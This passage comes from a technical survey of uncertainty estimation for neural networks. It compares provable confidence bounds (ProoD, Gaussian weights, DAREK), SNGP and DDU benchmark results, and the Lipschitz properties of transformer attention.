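pₖ(x) = s(x) · qₖ(x) + (1 − s(x))/K

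Since qₖ(x) is at most 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · s(x). With ten classes, if s is at most 0.2 throughout some neighbourhood, the confidence there is at most 0.28. This bound holds for any classifier network, so the proof only has to cover the discriminator.

ProoD uses interval bound propagation to bound s over a neighbourhood. It starts with an interval for each pixel and computes an interval for each hidden unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method ignores relations between units. If two units both equal a, their difference is always zero, but their intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up with depth, so the discriminator has only five layers besides pooling. During training, ProoD minimises the upper bound on s, not just its value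 at each unfamiliar image, while allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01.

A second proof covers inputs that grow without limit. The discriminator's last hidden layer is made of ReLU units, and training keeps all their output weights negative. Along a ray, each unit eventually grows linearly or stays constant, because a ReLU's output cannot fall below zero. In an ordinary ReLU classifier, this linear growth pushes the confidence in one class toward 1. In the discriminator, if at least one unit grows, the negative weights send the weighted sum to minus infinity, so s goes to zero and every class probability goes to 1/K.

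The exceptions are rays along which every unit in that layer stays constant. Confidence need not fall to 1/K along these rays, but it still cannot tend to 1, because with negative weights the sum never exceeds a fixed offset. Meinke and colleagues used gradient descent to look for such rays, but s fell to zero even in the worst of the 100 directions they found.

The table shows how well a CIFAR-10 model separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure is similar to CEDA but uses real photographs of other things instead of noise. ProoD's classifier is trained the same way. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound that holds even if an adversary changes every pixel of the unfamiliar images by up to 0.01.

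| Unfamiliar images | Outlier exposure | ProoD | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.461 | 0.629 |
| Street numbers | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 | 0.726 |
| Classrooms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.781 |

A guaranteed AUROC near 0.5 should be compared with the AUROC of other models under attack, which can fall far below chance. Meinke and colleagues' attacks reduced outlier exposure to 0.03 or less on all three sets and an ACET model to 0.04 on CIFAR-100 images. For ProoD, the attacks lowered the AUROC to within 0.014 of the guaranteed values, so a better method of proof could hardly raise those guarantees. The guarantee was much weaker, at 0.173, for a model trained on CIFAR-100 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10.

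The discriminator is poor at recognising unfamiliar photographs by itself. ProoD's good results on unaltered images come mainly from outlier exposure, and the discriminator matters when an adversary has misled the classifier. At the thresholds people would want in practice, such as accepting 95 per cent of familiar images, neither ProoD nor any other current method can guarantee a non-trivial limit on the share of altered unfamiliar images that the detector also accepts.

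ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99 per cent, against 95.01 for an ordinary network. The discriminator increases the classifier's memory use by less than a third, but it took about 16 hours to train, compared with a little over four for the classifier. Both the discriminator and the classifier need a suitable set of unfamiliar images for training. One can also add a discriminator to an existing classifier, though the guarantees are then slightly weaker.

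### Gaussian weights

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a limit on confidence without a model of unfamiliar images. They replace the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values. For two classes, they use the same adjustment as SNGP, dividing the mean logit difference by √(1 + (π/8)v), where v is the variance of that difference. Since the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, the adjusted difference approaches a constant set by the ratio of their slopes. If the mean grows with slope 2 and the standard deviation with slope 1, the constant is 2/√(π/8), or 3.19, and confidence tends to 0.96. Ratios of 4 and 0.5 would give limits of 0.998 and 0.69.

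The theorem bounds this limit by

1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ_min)))

where μ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and λ_min is their smallest variance in any direction. More training data make the weights more certain, so λ_min shrinks and the bound moves towards 1. One can push it down by choosing a larger prior variance, but this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues choose the prior variance using both familiar validation images and random noise.

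In practice the limit varied a great deal. The test inputs were noise images multiplied by 2,000, and the networks had ten classes, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Putting a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights reduced average confidence from 0.987 to 0.174 for CIFAR-10, but it stayed at 0.999 for handwritten digits. Extending the distribution to the weights in every layer lowered the digit figure to 0.556 but increased the prediction time for the test set from 0.9 to 21.5 seconds.

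The last-layer method takes little compute. Fitting it on CIFAR-10 took 23 seconds, and predictions on the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. It also preserves the decision boundary between two classes. But on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it lowered the average confidence on familiar images from 0.963 to 0.764, a large drop for a method that leaves the decisions unchanged.

### Adding infinitely many features

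Confidence falls all the way to one half only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. Kristiadi and colleagues achieve this by adding a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units, with kinks spread evenly from the origin outwards. A unit with its kink at c outputs x − c when x is greater than c, so it contributes variance proportional to (x − c)². The total from a finite number of units eventually grows as x², but with infinitely many, more units keep switching on as x grows, and the total is proportional to the integral of (x − c)² over c from 0 to x, which is x³/3. A mirrored set of units covers negative inputs. For inputs with several coordinates, the added variance is the average over the coordinates.

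The table applies this to the earlier network whose logit difference is 2x. The third column assumes a standard deviation of x, and the fourth adds x³/3 to the variance.

| Input x | Fixed weights | Gaussian weights | With infinitely many added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
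| 1,000 | practically 1 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The confidence still rises at first. It then falls slowly, because the adjusted logit difference shrinks only as 1/√x and so halves only when the distance quadruples. A larger added variance would speed up the fall but also reduce confidence near the data. When Kristiadi and colleagues magnified test images, the confidence reached its minimum at fairly small factors.

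Their theorem shows that, for any number of classes K, every class probability tends to 1/K along every ray from the origin. It assumes that the network's output is approximately linear in its weights and uses the same approximation as above for averaging the softmax. The extension can be added to a trained network with Gaussian weights, leaves its mean logits almost unchanged and adds little computation at prediction time.

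The added variance depends on distance from the origin, where the data are assumed to lie, and not on distance from any training example. In the earlier example with two clusters, the origin is the empty midpoint between them, so the method adds variance at the centre of each cluster but none at the midpoint.

To make the method more useful near the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the kernel to the features in the hidden layers. They set a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, averaged over five test sets. The extension cut this share from 24.8 to 3.9 per cent for handwritten digits, but only from 29.8 to 29.6 per cent for CIFAR-10. Adjusting the variance using noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2 per cent but made calibration slightly worse.

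### Error bounds for spline networks

DAREK, short for distance-aware error for Kolmogorov networks, bounds the prediction error itself. It applies to networks in which each connection passes its input through a spline, whose polynomial pieces meet at points called knots. DAREK places the knots at selected training inputs. For a function of one variable and pieces of degree k, a spline that passes through the true values at the knots satisfies

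error ≤ L/(k + 1)! · |product of (x − τ) over k + 1 nearby knots τ|

where L limits how quickly the k-th derivative of the true function can change. With straight-line pieces, L = 1 and knots at 0 and 2, the bound is zero at both knots, 0.5 halfway between them and 7.5 at x = 5. Since a trained network rarely matches the knots exactly, DAREK adds a term for its observed errors there. The proof depends on L, which the training data alone cannot reveal.

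*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) tests the bound on a cosine curve with 20 training points, nine of which serve as knots. The bound contained the true curve everywhere, although the fitted curve was not exact. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to networks that combine spline layers with ordinary ones.

With more than one input coordinate, the bound can vanish where there are no data. DAREK adds up a separate bound for each coordinate, so the total is zero wherever every coordinate matches some knot, even if the matches come from different knots. Ataei and colleagues give the example of knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The first coordinates are −1 and 1 and the second are 0 and 2, which makes a grid of four points:

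| Grid point | Training input there? | Distance to nearest knot | Interpolation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | No | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | No | 2 | 0 |

They call the last two "fictitious knots". The centre of the grid, (0, 1), is closer to the real knots than these two are, and the bound there is 1 with straight-line pieces and L = 1. In general, m knots in n dimensions produce mⁿ grid points, of which only m are real knots.

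Besides undermining distance awareness, a bound of zero at a fictitious knot can be wrong. The function x₁ − x₂ + 1 is zero at both real knots and −2 at (−1, 2). It has no curvature, so L can be zero. A model that outputs zero everywhere matches the function at both real knots, so the interpolation bound is zero everywhere, although the model's error at (−1, 2) is 2. The one-variable theorem needs the value of each coordinate's function at its knots, but the data provide only the sum of those values. A network trained on many other points may well be accurate at a fictitious knot, but the bound does not prove it.

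Ataei and colleagues' correction, called drainage, keeps DAREK's bound in a small box around each real knot. Elsewhere, it uses the larger of that bound and

η · d/Δ

where d is the distance to the nearest real knot, Δ is the distance from that knot to its nearest fictitious neighbour and η is a chosen constant. At (−1, 2) in the example, d and Δ are both 2, so the uncertainty rises from zero to η.

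If the boxes are small enough and η is large enough, uncertainty provably never falls as an input moves straight away from its nearest real knot. These conditions make the new term at least as large as DAREK's error bound everywhere outside the boxes, so the corrected uncertainty there is just a multiple of the distance to the nearest knot and does not depend on the error bound. A smaller η retains more of the original bound but loses the guarantee.

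On their sampled measure, which counts how often uncertainty rises or stays the same with distance, the correction helped in both tests:

| Problem | Network | DAREK | With drainage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | One layer | 84.3% | 99.5% |
| Two dimensions | Two layers | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Face images, 100 dimensions | One layer | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| Face images, 100 dimensions | Two layers | 95.7% | 98.4% |

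Ataei and colleagues summarise this as a rise from roughly 85 to 98–99 per cent, but the 85 per cent applies only to the two-dimensional problem. DAREK did better in 100 dimensions, even though nearly all the grid points there are fictitious, because a random test point is hardly ever close to a knot in every coordinate at once. The measure therefore rarely detects the failure. Their analysis also covers only the first layer.

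### Far away and nearby

DAREK bounds errors instead of class probabilities. The proofs for the classifiers differ in the limit they establish, whether they include a distance, and whether they cover the neighbourhood of a given input.

| Design | Limit of confidence far away | States a distance? | Bound around a given input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 1 in almost every direction | No | No |
| CCU | 1/K | Yes | Yes |
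| ProoD | 1/K, with possible exceptions | No | Yes |
| Gaussian last layer, two classes | A constant below 1 | No | No |
| Infinitely many added features | 1/K | No | No |

A limit by itself guarantees little about images, since valid CIFAR-10 images are never more than about 55 units apart. A classifier could behave like an ordinary ReLU network up to a distance of 1,000, with its confidence falling only beyond that. Its confidence would still have a limit of 1/K, but it would be as overconfident as the ReLU network on every valid image.

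The bounds of CCU and ProoD do apply to valid images, but one has to compute them for each input, and they may be high. If ProoD's discriminator classifies an unfamiliar photograph as familiar, the bound around that photograph is close to 1. The proof does not limit how often this happens with new kinds of images.

The proofs did not improve detection of near-OOD images. When CIFAR-10 models had to recognise CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, CCU reached an AUROC of 0.942, and outlier exposure, which has no guarantee, reached 0.953. In ProoD's tests, which used a different collection of unfamiliar training images, the figures were 0.898 and 0.911.

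Proofs about near-OOD images are harder because one would first have to define such images mathematically. Distance is enough to define inputs far from all the data, but no simple distance between pixel values separates CIFAR-10's truck class from CIFAR-100's bus class.

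## How well do the fixes work in tests?

In most tests of these methods, researchers train a network on one image dataset, compute its uncertainty on new images from that dataset and from another, and report the AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty scores separate the two groups. The usual pair is CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of street numbers.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. Suppose the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.96, a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the familiar images also accepts 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. At an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold set by the same rule accepts about two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

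The recipe uses only one or two unfamiliar collections, so it can't show whether uncertainty rises steadily with distance. It also doesn't measure the level of confidence or whether the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes on familiar classes. The unfamiliar collection may also contain familiar objects, and if a tenth of its images did, a perfect detector would score only about 0.95. NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images for ImageNet models, was created because earlier sets had this fault, and its makers inspected all 5,879 images by hand.

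### SNGP with and without its two parts

SNGP combines spectral normalisation in the hidden layers with a Gaussian process output layer. Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on a Wide ResNet, with ten training runs per design. They used the largest class probability as the score.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 against street numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against street numbers | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
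|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| GP layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |

On these images, most of the improvement came from the GP output layer. Spectral normalisation by itself had almost no effect. Adding it to the GP layer helped only in the third column, by 0.011, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 between runs.

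This fits poorly with the theory, which requires both parts, but it doesn't show that the hidden layers are unimportant. Even the plain Wide ResNet has skip connections, which may already prevent the worst feature collapse. Replacing DUQ's radial layer with the GP layer while keeping DUQ's gradient penalty gave 0.939 and 0.777 against street numbers, worse than the GP layer without any constraint.

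The gains are also mostly on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, SNGP raised the plain network's score by at most 0.009, and the ensemble did better than SNGP. An ensemble of SNGP networks did better still on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.967 against street numbers and 0.920 against CIFAR-100.

Two changes unrelated to SNGP's design had larger effects. The first was AugMix, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. It raised the plain CIFAR-10 network from 0.893 to 0.923 against CIFAR-100, but hardly helped in the reverse direction. The second was the Dempster–Shafer score, which takes account of the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Using this score, Liu and colleagues reached 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against street numbers. The change of score added 0.024, compared with 0.014 from replacing the plain network with SNGP.

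### Calibration

The GP layer improved calibration much more than detection. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better). The corrupted test sets contain the same images with noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity.

| ECE | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | ImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.032 | 0.103 |
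| Spectral normalisation only | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| GP layer only | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.017 | 0.047 |

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the GP layer cut calibration error by more than three quarters, but the comparison doesn't include a plain network with temperature scaling. Liu and colleagues tune the GP's prior variance on held-out images and liken its effect to that of a temperature, so some of the gain may come from that tuning alone.

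A method can also detect unfamiliar images well but be badly calibrated. IsoMax+, which trains a network to place each image close to a prototype of its class, scored 0.918 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the best result for a single network without augmentation. Its calibration error was 0.525 because its confidence on familiar images was far too low.

Averaging the predictions of several networks tends to lower confidence. This helps when the networks are overconfident, but it can worsen calibration when they are already well calibrated. On ImageNet, an ensemble of SNGP networks had a calibration error of 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP network.

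The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 and measured accuracy and calibration. They show that SNGP can be trained with a thousand classes, which DUQ could not do without losing accuracy. They did not measure OOD detection, so they do not show whether SNGP recognises unfamiliar images at that scale.

### Unknown bacteria

Both parts of SNGP helped on genetic sequences. The task was to identify ten classes of bacteria and to flag sequences from sixty other classes, discovered later, as unfamiliar. This is closer to real use than telling animals from house numbers, because 60 to 80 per cent of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes.

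| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.4 | 0.049 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 85.6 | 0.025 | 0.658 |
| GP layer only | 85.2 | 0.041 | 0.654 |
| Both (SNGP) | 85.7 | 0.019 | 0.672 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 87.2 | 0.014 | 0.671 |

The two improvements are roughly additive. Spectral normalisation also raised accuracy by more than a percentage point, so it may have helped by reducing overfitting as well as by preserving distances. A score of 0.672 is still poor. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the known bacteria would also accept about 85 per cent of the unknown ones.

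### The same methods in other hands

SNGP's scores differ from paper to paper. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, who developed DUQ and DUE, ran their own comparison on CIFAR-10 and images of street numbers, also with a Wide ResNet, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.2 | 0.932 | 1 |
| DUQ | 94.9 | 0.940 | 3.5 |
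| SNGP | 96.0 | 0.940 | 1 |
| DUE | 95.6 | 0.958 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6 | 0.967 | 5 |

DUE came close to the ensemble at a fifth of the cost. But SNGP scored 0.940 here and 0.960 in its developers' paper, which is slightly above DUE's 0.958. The two papers therefore don't settle which method is better. Two further groups have tested SNGP on the same pair of datasets:

| Test by | Uncertainty score | SNGP | Ensemble |
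|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Largest class probability | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | Entropy | 0.940 | 0.967 |
| Postels and colleagues | Dempster–Shafer for SNGP, mutual information for the ensemble | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Hofman and colleagues | Mutual information | 0.884 | 0.948 |

SNGP beats the ensemble only in its developers' own test. The tests use different networks, settings and scores, so their results could disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Still, the disagreement makes a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in a single paper weak evidence for a method.

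The disagreement is larger for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which measures feature density. Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU outperforms DUQ and SNGP and matches ensembles in several tests, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against street numbers and Tiny-ImageNet, and ImageNet against ImageNet-O. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they report an AUROC of 0.91. Hofman and colleagues got nearly the same result, 0.899, but Postels and colleagues got 0.638. Against street numbers, Postels and colleagues got 0.663, far below SNGP's 0.925.

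Run-to-run variation was only 0.004 in the CIFAR-100 test, so chance can't explain the gap. Postels and colleagues used a less accurate network, which classified 88 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, and compressed its features to 100 numbers. These differences may explain the gap, because a density estimate depends heavily on its features.

### Does the uncertainty predict mistakes?

A model can be highly uncertain about images of street numbers, which are unlike its training data, and still have low uncertainty when it misclassifies a foggy road. Postels and colleagues therefore tested whether these methods' uncertainty estimates predict errors as the input gradually changes. They call this calibration, but they measure only how the estimates rank predictions, because most of the methods don't output probabilities to compare with accuracy.

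The tests use two measures. The first is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. The second, rAULC, ranks predictions from most to least certain and, at each point in the ranking, divides the accuracy so far by the accuracy of a random order. The average of these ratios, minus 1, is then divided by its value for a perfect order, so a perfect order scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

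For example, suppose a model makes four predictions which, ordered from most to least certain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The running accuracy is 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, while a random order would give 0.5 throughout. The ratio of the first to the second averages 1.33, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.33. A perfect order would leave 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.33 divided by 0.58, or 0.57. The AUROC is 0.75.

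The image tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels. Postels and colleagues also extended SNGP, DDU and MIR to semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. They used corrupted versions of Cityscapes (a collection of street photographs) and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They trained the CARLA networks on midday scenes from four simulated towns, then lowered the sun in small steps to five degrees below the horizon. They also increased the rain in four steps.

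| AUROC for errors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
| Posterior Network | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |
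| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |

Like DDU, MIR and DCU measure the density of the features. MIR also trains its network to reconstruct the input, and DCU uses contrastive training. DUQ has no results on CIFAR-100 or segmentation because it failed to converge on them. The other missing results are for methods that Postels and colleagues judged impractical for segmentation.

They conclude that these methods are poorly calibrated when the data shift, and that only SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy. SNGP does beat it in the first three columns, but on CARLA it scored slightly lower on both measures. Softmax entropy had the best rAULC there, at 0.818, ahead of SNGP at 0.813 and the ensemble at 0.812. So on the most realistic shift, none of the more elaborate methods clearly improved on an ordinary network.

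In one example with the sun below the horizon, all the networks shown labelled the sky as a building, and the ordinary softmax network was the most confident in this wrong label.

DDU had the lowest score in every column except Cityscapes, where MIR scored 0.002 lower. On CARLA, DDU's uncertainty ranked errors slightly worse than guessing would. Postels and colleagues explain that density reflects where the features lie but not what the network predicts from them. An ambiguous image can have ordinary features, and an unusual image may be easy to classify. At dusk, for instance, every pixel looks less like the training data, including the road pixels that the network still classifies correctly.

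This is partly a test of something DDU wasn't meant to do. Mukhoti and colleagues use density only to decide whether an input is familiar, and then rely on softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues ranked predictions by density alone, so their result is a reason for caution about using density as the only signal, but it doesn't show how well density and entropy work together.

### Does a stricter constraint help?

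If these methods work because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should improve their uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues checked this with small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They computed the rank correlation between regularisation strength and rAULC, where a correlation of 1 means the two always rise together.

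The correlation was 0.96 for MIR, 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. Only MIR, whose constraint does not involve distances, showed a clear benefit. This fits Postels and colleagues' doubt that distances between pixel values mean much for images.

The experiment has weaknesses as a test of the theory. The networks were plain stacks of three hidden layers, without the skip connections that spectral normalisation needs to prevent collapse. When tuning SNGP and DDU, Postels and colleagues also tried limits from 1 to 15, but the guarantee against collapse requires a limit below 1.

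Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularisation strength by its loss on validation images from the training distribution. This tuning can't detect the benefits of a distance constraint, which appear only on unfamiliar images. For DUQ, the best weight for the gradient penalty was zero on both digits and CIFAR-10, so their DUQ results come from a network without any distance constraint.

### The 2026 benchmark

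The largest recent comparison is the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues ran in 2026 with their *probly* package. On ImageNet, it covers 24 methods, including the plain network. For near-OOD images they used NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. For far-OOD images they used textures and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The table gives some of the AUROCs, averaged over three runs.

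| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper (ten networks) | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
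| DUQ | – | – | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

On ImageNet, SNGP ranked 15th on near-OOD images and 16th on far-OOD images, below the plain network on both. It also ranked below the plain network on CIFAR-10. DDU was among the top five methods on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it tied for 21st on near-OOD images and ranked eighth on far-OOD images. Posterior Network ranked last in both ImageNet tests.

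The credal wrapper's lead again shows how much the choice of uncertainty measure matters. The wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probabilities assigned by any network, then measures uncertainty by how much the entropy can vary within those limits. This change alone raised the near-OOD score on ImageNet from 0.783 to 0.800.

SNGP's low ranking may also be partly due to the score used to measure its uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues drew 100 samples of its logits and used their mutual information, which measures only how much the samples disagree. But far from the training data, SNGP's confidence falls mainly because the mean logits return to zero, and mutual information can miss much of that. When Hofman and colleagues replaced the entropy in the calculation with a measure based on the top class alone, SNGP's AUROC on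 iNaturalist fell from 0.781 to 0.506. That version of the score is zero whenever all the samples favour the same class. They did not report SNGP's detection results using the largest class probability, the score Liu and colleagues had used.

Hofman and colleagues also started the ImageNet models from pretrained weights and trained them for 20 more epochs. Many people would apply these methods this way in practice, but it probably disadvantages designs that change the hidden layers or replace the output layer. It also affects ensembles, because networks that start from the same weights end up more alike.

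DDU has a more basic difficulty on ImageNet, where each class has about 1,280 training images, fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's features. A class's covariance matrix therefore has no inverse without some correction. Müller and Hein remarked that nobody had made mixtures with a separate covariance matrix for each class work on ImageNet. DDU's near-OOD score supports them, but its far-OOD score is better than their remark suggests.

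### Using the uncertainty to make decisions

In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. Hofman and colleagues rejected a growing share of the ImageNet test images and averaged the accuracy on the rest. The plain network scored 0.927, the ensemble 0.935, DDU 0.928 and SNGP 0.892. DDU scored close to the plain network because the benchmark uses DDU's softmax entropy for this task instead of its density.

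DUE did better in a medical test of the same idea. van Amersfoort and colleagues used about 750 records from a programme for infants to predict how much a treatment would help each child, and referred the most uncertain 10 per cent of cases to an expert. Compared with referring cases at random, this reduced the typical error on the remaining cases from 0.91 to 0.48 for DUE, and from 1.14 to 0.76 for an ensemble of five networks. In a harder version, where the children in the test differed more from those in the training data and half the cases went to the expert, the two methods gained about equally.

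Active learning gave less encouraging results. Hofman and colleagues let each method choose which CIFAR-10 images to label, starting with 1,000 labelled images and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. A plain network averaged 0.794 accuracy when it chose images at random and 0.815 when it chose images with a small gap between the two most probable classes. DUQ averaged 0.824, DDU 0.814 and the ensemble 0.843, but SNGP averaged only 0.739.

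On a table of handwritten letter measurements, SNGP averaged 0.286 and DUQ 0.202, while the plain network with randomly chosen examples averaged 0.934. Poorly chosen examples can't account for a gap that large, so the SNGP and DUQ networks must have failed to learn with the settings used.

### Cost

These methods are attractive mainly because they need only one network. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues took about 3 hours to train a single model and 25 hours to train an ensemble. They recommend ensembles for good results on every task, and DDU when efficiency also matters. The advice about DDU is consistent with their CIFAR-10 results, but on ImageNet, DDU's density was much worse than the plain network's softmax at detecting near-OOD images.

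Postels and colleagues measured the time per image on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Training (ms) | Prediction (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten samples | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DUE | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |

All the single-network methods need little compute for prediction. Training took about twice as long with spectral normalisation, although van Amersfoort and colleagues had measured an increase of only about 4 per cent for DUE. The smaller figure is closer to the expected increase, since normalising the weights takes about as much computation as passing one extra image through the network for each batch. The rest of the slowdown is probably due to the implementation.

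The fixes usually reduce accuracy only slightly. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SNGP lost 0.1 percentage points on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, DUE lost 0.6 points and DUQ lost 1.3. Postels and colleagues measured a much larger loss for Posterior Network on CIFAR-100, where it reached 52 per cent accuracy and the plain network reached 61. They attribute the loss to Posterior Network's normalising flows, which were stable only with ten or fewer features, too few to separate a hundred classes well.

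## Do the fixes carry over to transformers and language models?

Researchers designed and tested most of these methods on images, whose pixel values can change by any small amount. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A language model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors to its hidden layers. The theorem about ReLU networks far from their data doesn't apply directly to text, because it involves multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers, which can't be done to a sentence.

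Counting the words that differ between two texts is a poor measure of distance. A single "not" can reverse a meaning, and "The drug is safe" and "Patients tolerate this medicine well" mean nearly the same but share no words. Methods for text therefore compare learned vectors, usually the average over all the tokens, but an average can hide small, important changes. Adding one word to a 99-word text moves the average of the input embeddings by only a hundredth of the distance between the new word's embedding and the old average. Later layers have to amplify that change for the model to respond to it, and a strict limit on how far they stretch distances makes this harder.

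### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, combine information from different tokens through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between learned transformations of the token vectors.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. The case where each of N tokens is a single number shows why. The output for token i is then

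fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(a xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a xᵢxₖ)

where a is a product of learned weights. At xᵢ = 0 every exponent is zero, so all the weights equal 1/N and the output is the plain average of the tokens. Raising xᵢ by a small amount δ adds aδxⱼ to the j-th exponent. This shifts weight towards the tokens with larger values and raises the average by aδ times their variance. Including the token's own share of the average, the derivative is

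∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = 1/N + a · variance of x₁, …, x_N

The variance has no upper limit, so the derivative has none either. For example, if the tokens are 0, 100 and −100 and a = 1, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5.

Spectral normalisation of the weight matrices cannot fix this, because it only makes *a* smaller. The weights alone give a bound for fully connected and convolutional layers, but a bound for attention also requires a limit on the inputs.

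Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention that does have a finite constant. It replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that

Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖² / √m)

where m is the number of dimensions in each attention head. This is a radial kernel, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Tokens far from xᵢ get practically no weight, which keeps the weighted variance bounded. Ordinary attention uses different matrices for the two tokens, but here both must use the same matrix W, or the constant is again infinite. The table gives the derivative for tokens 0, s and −s with all learned weights equal to 1.

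| s | Dot-product attention | Distance-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

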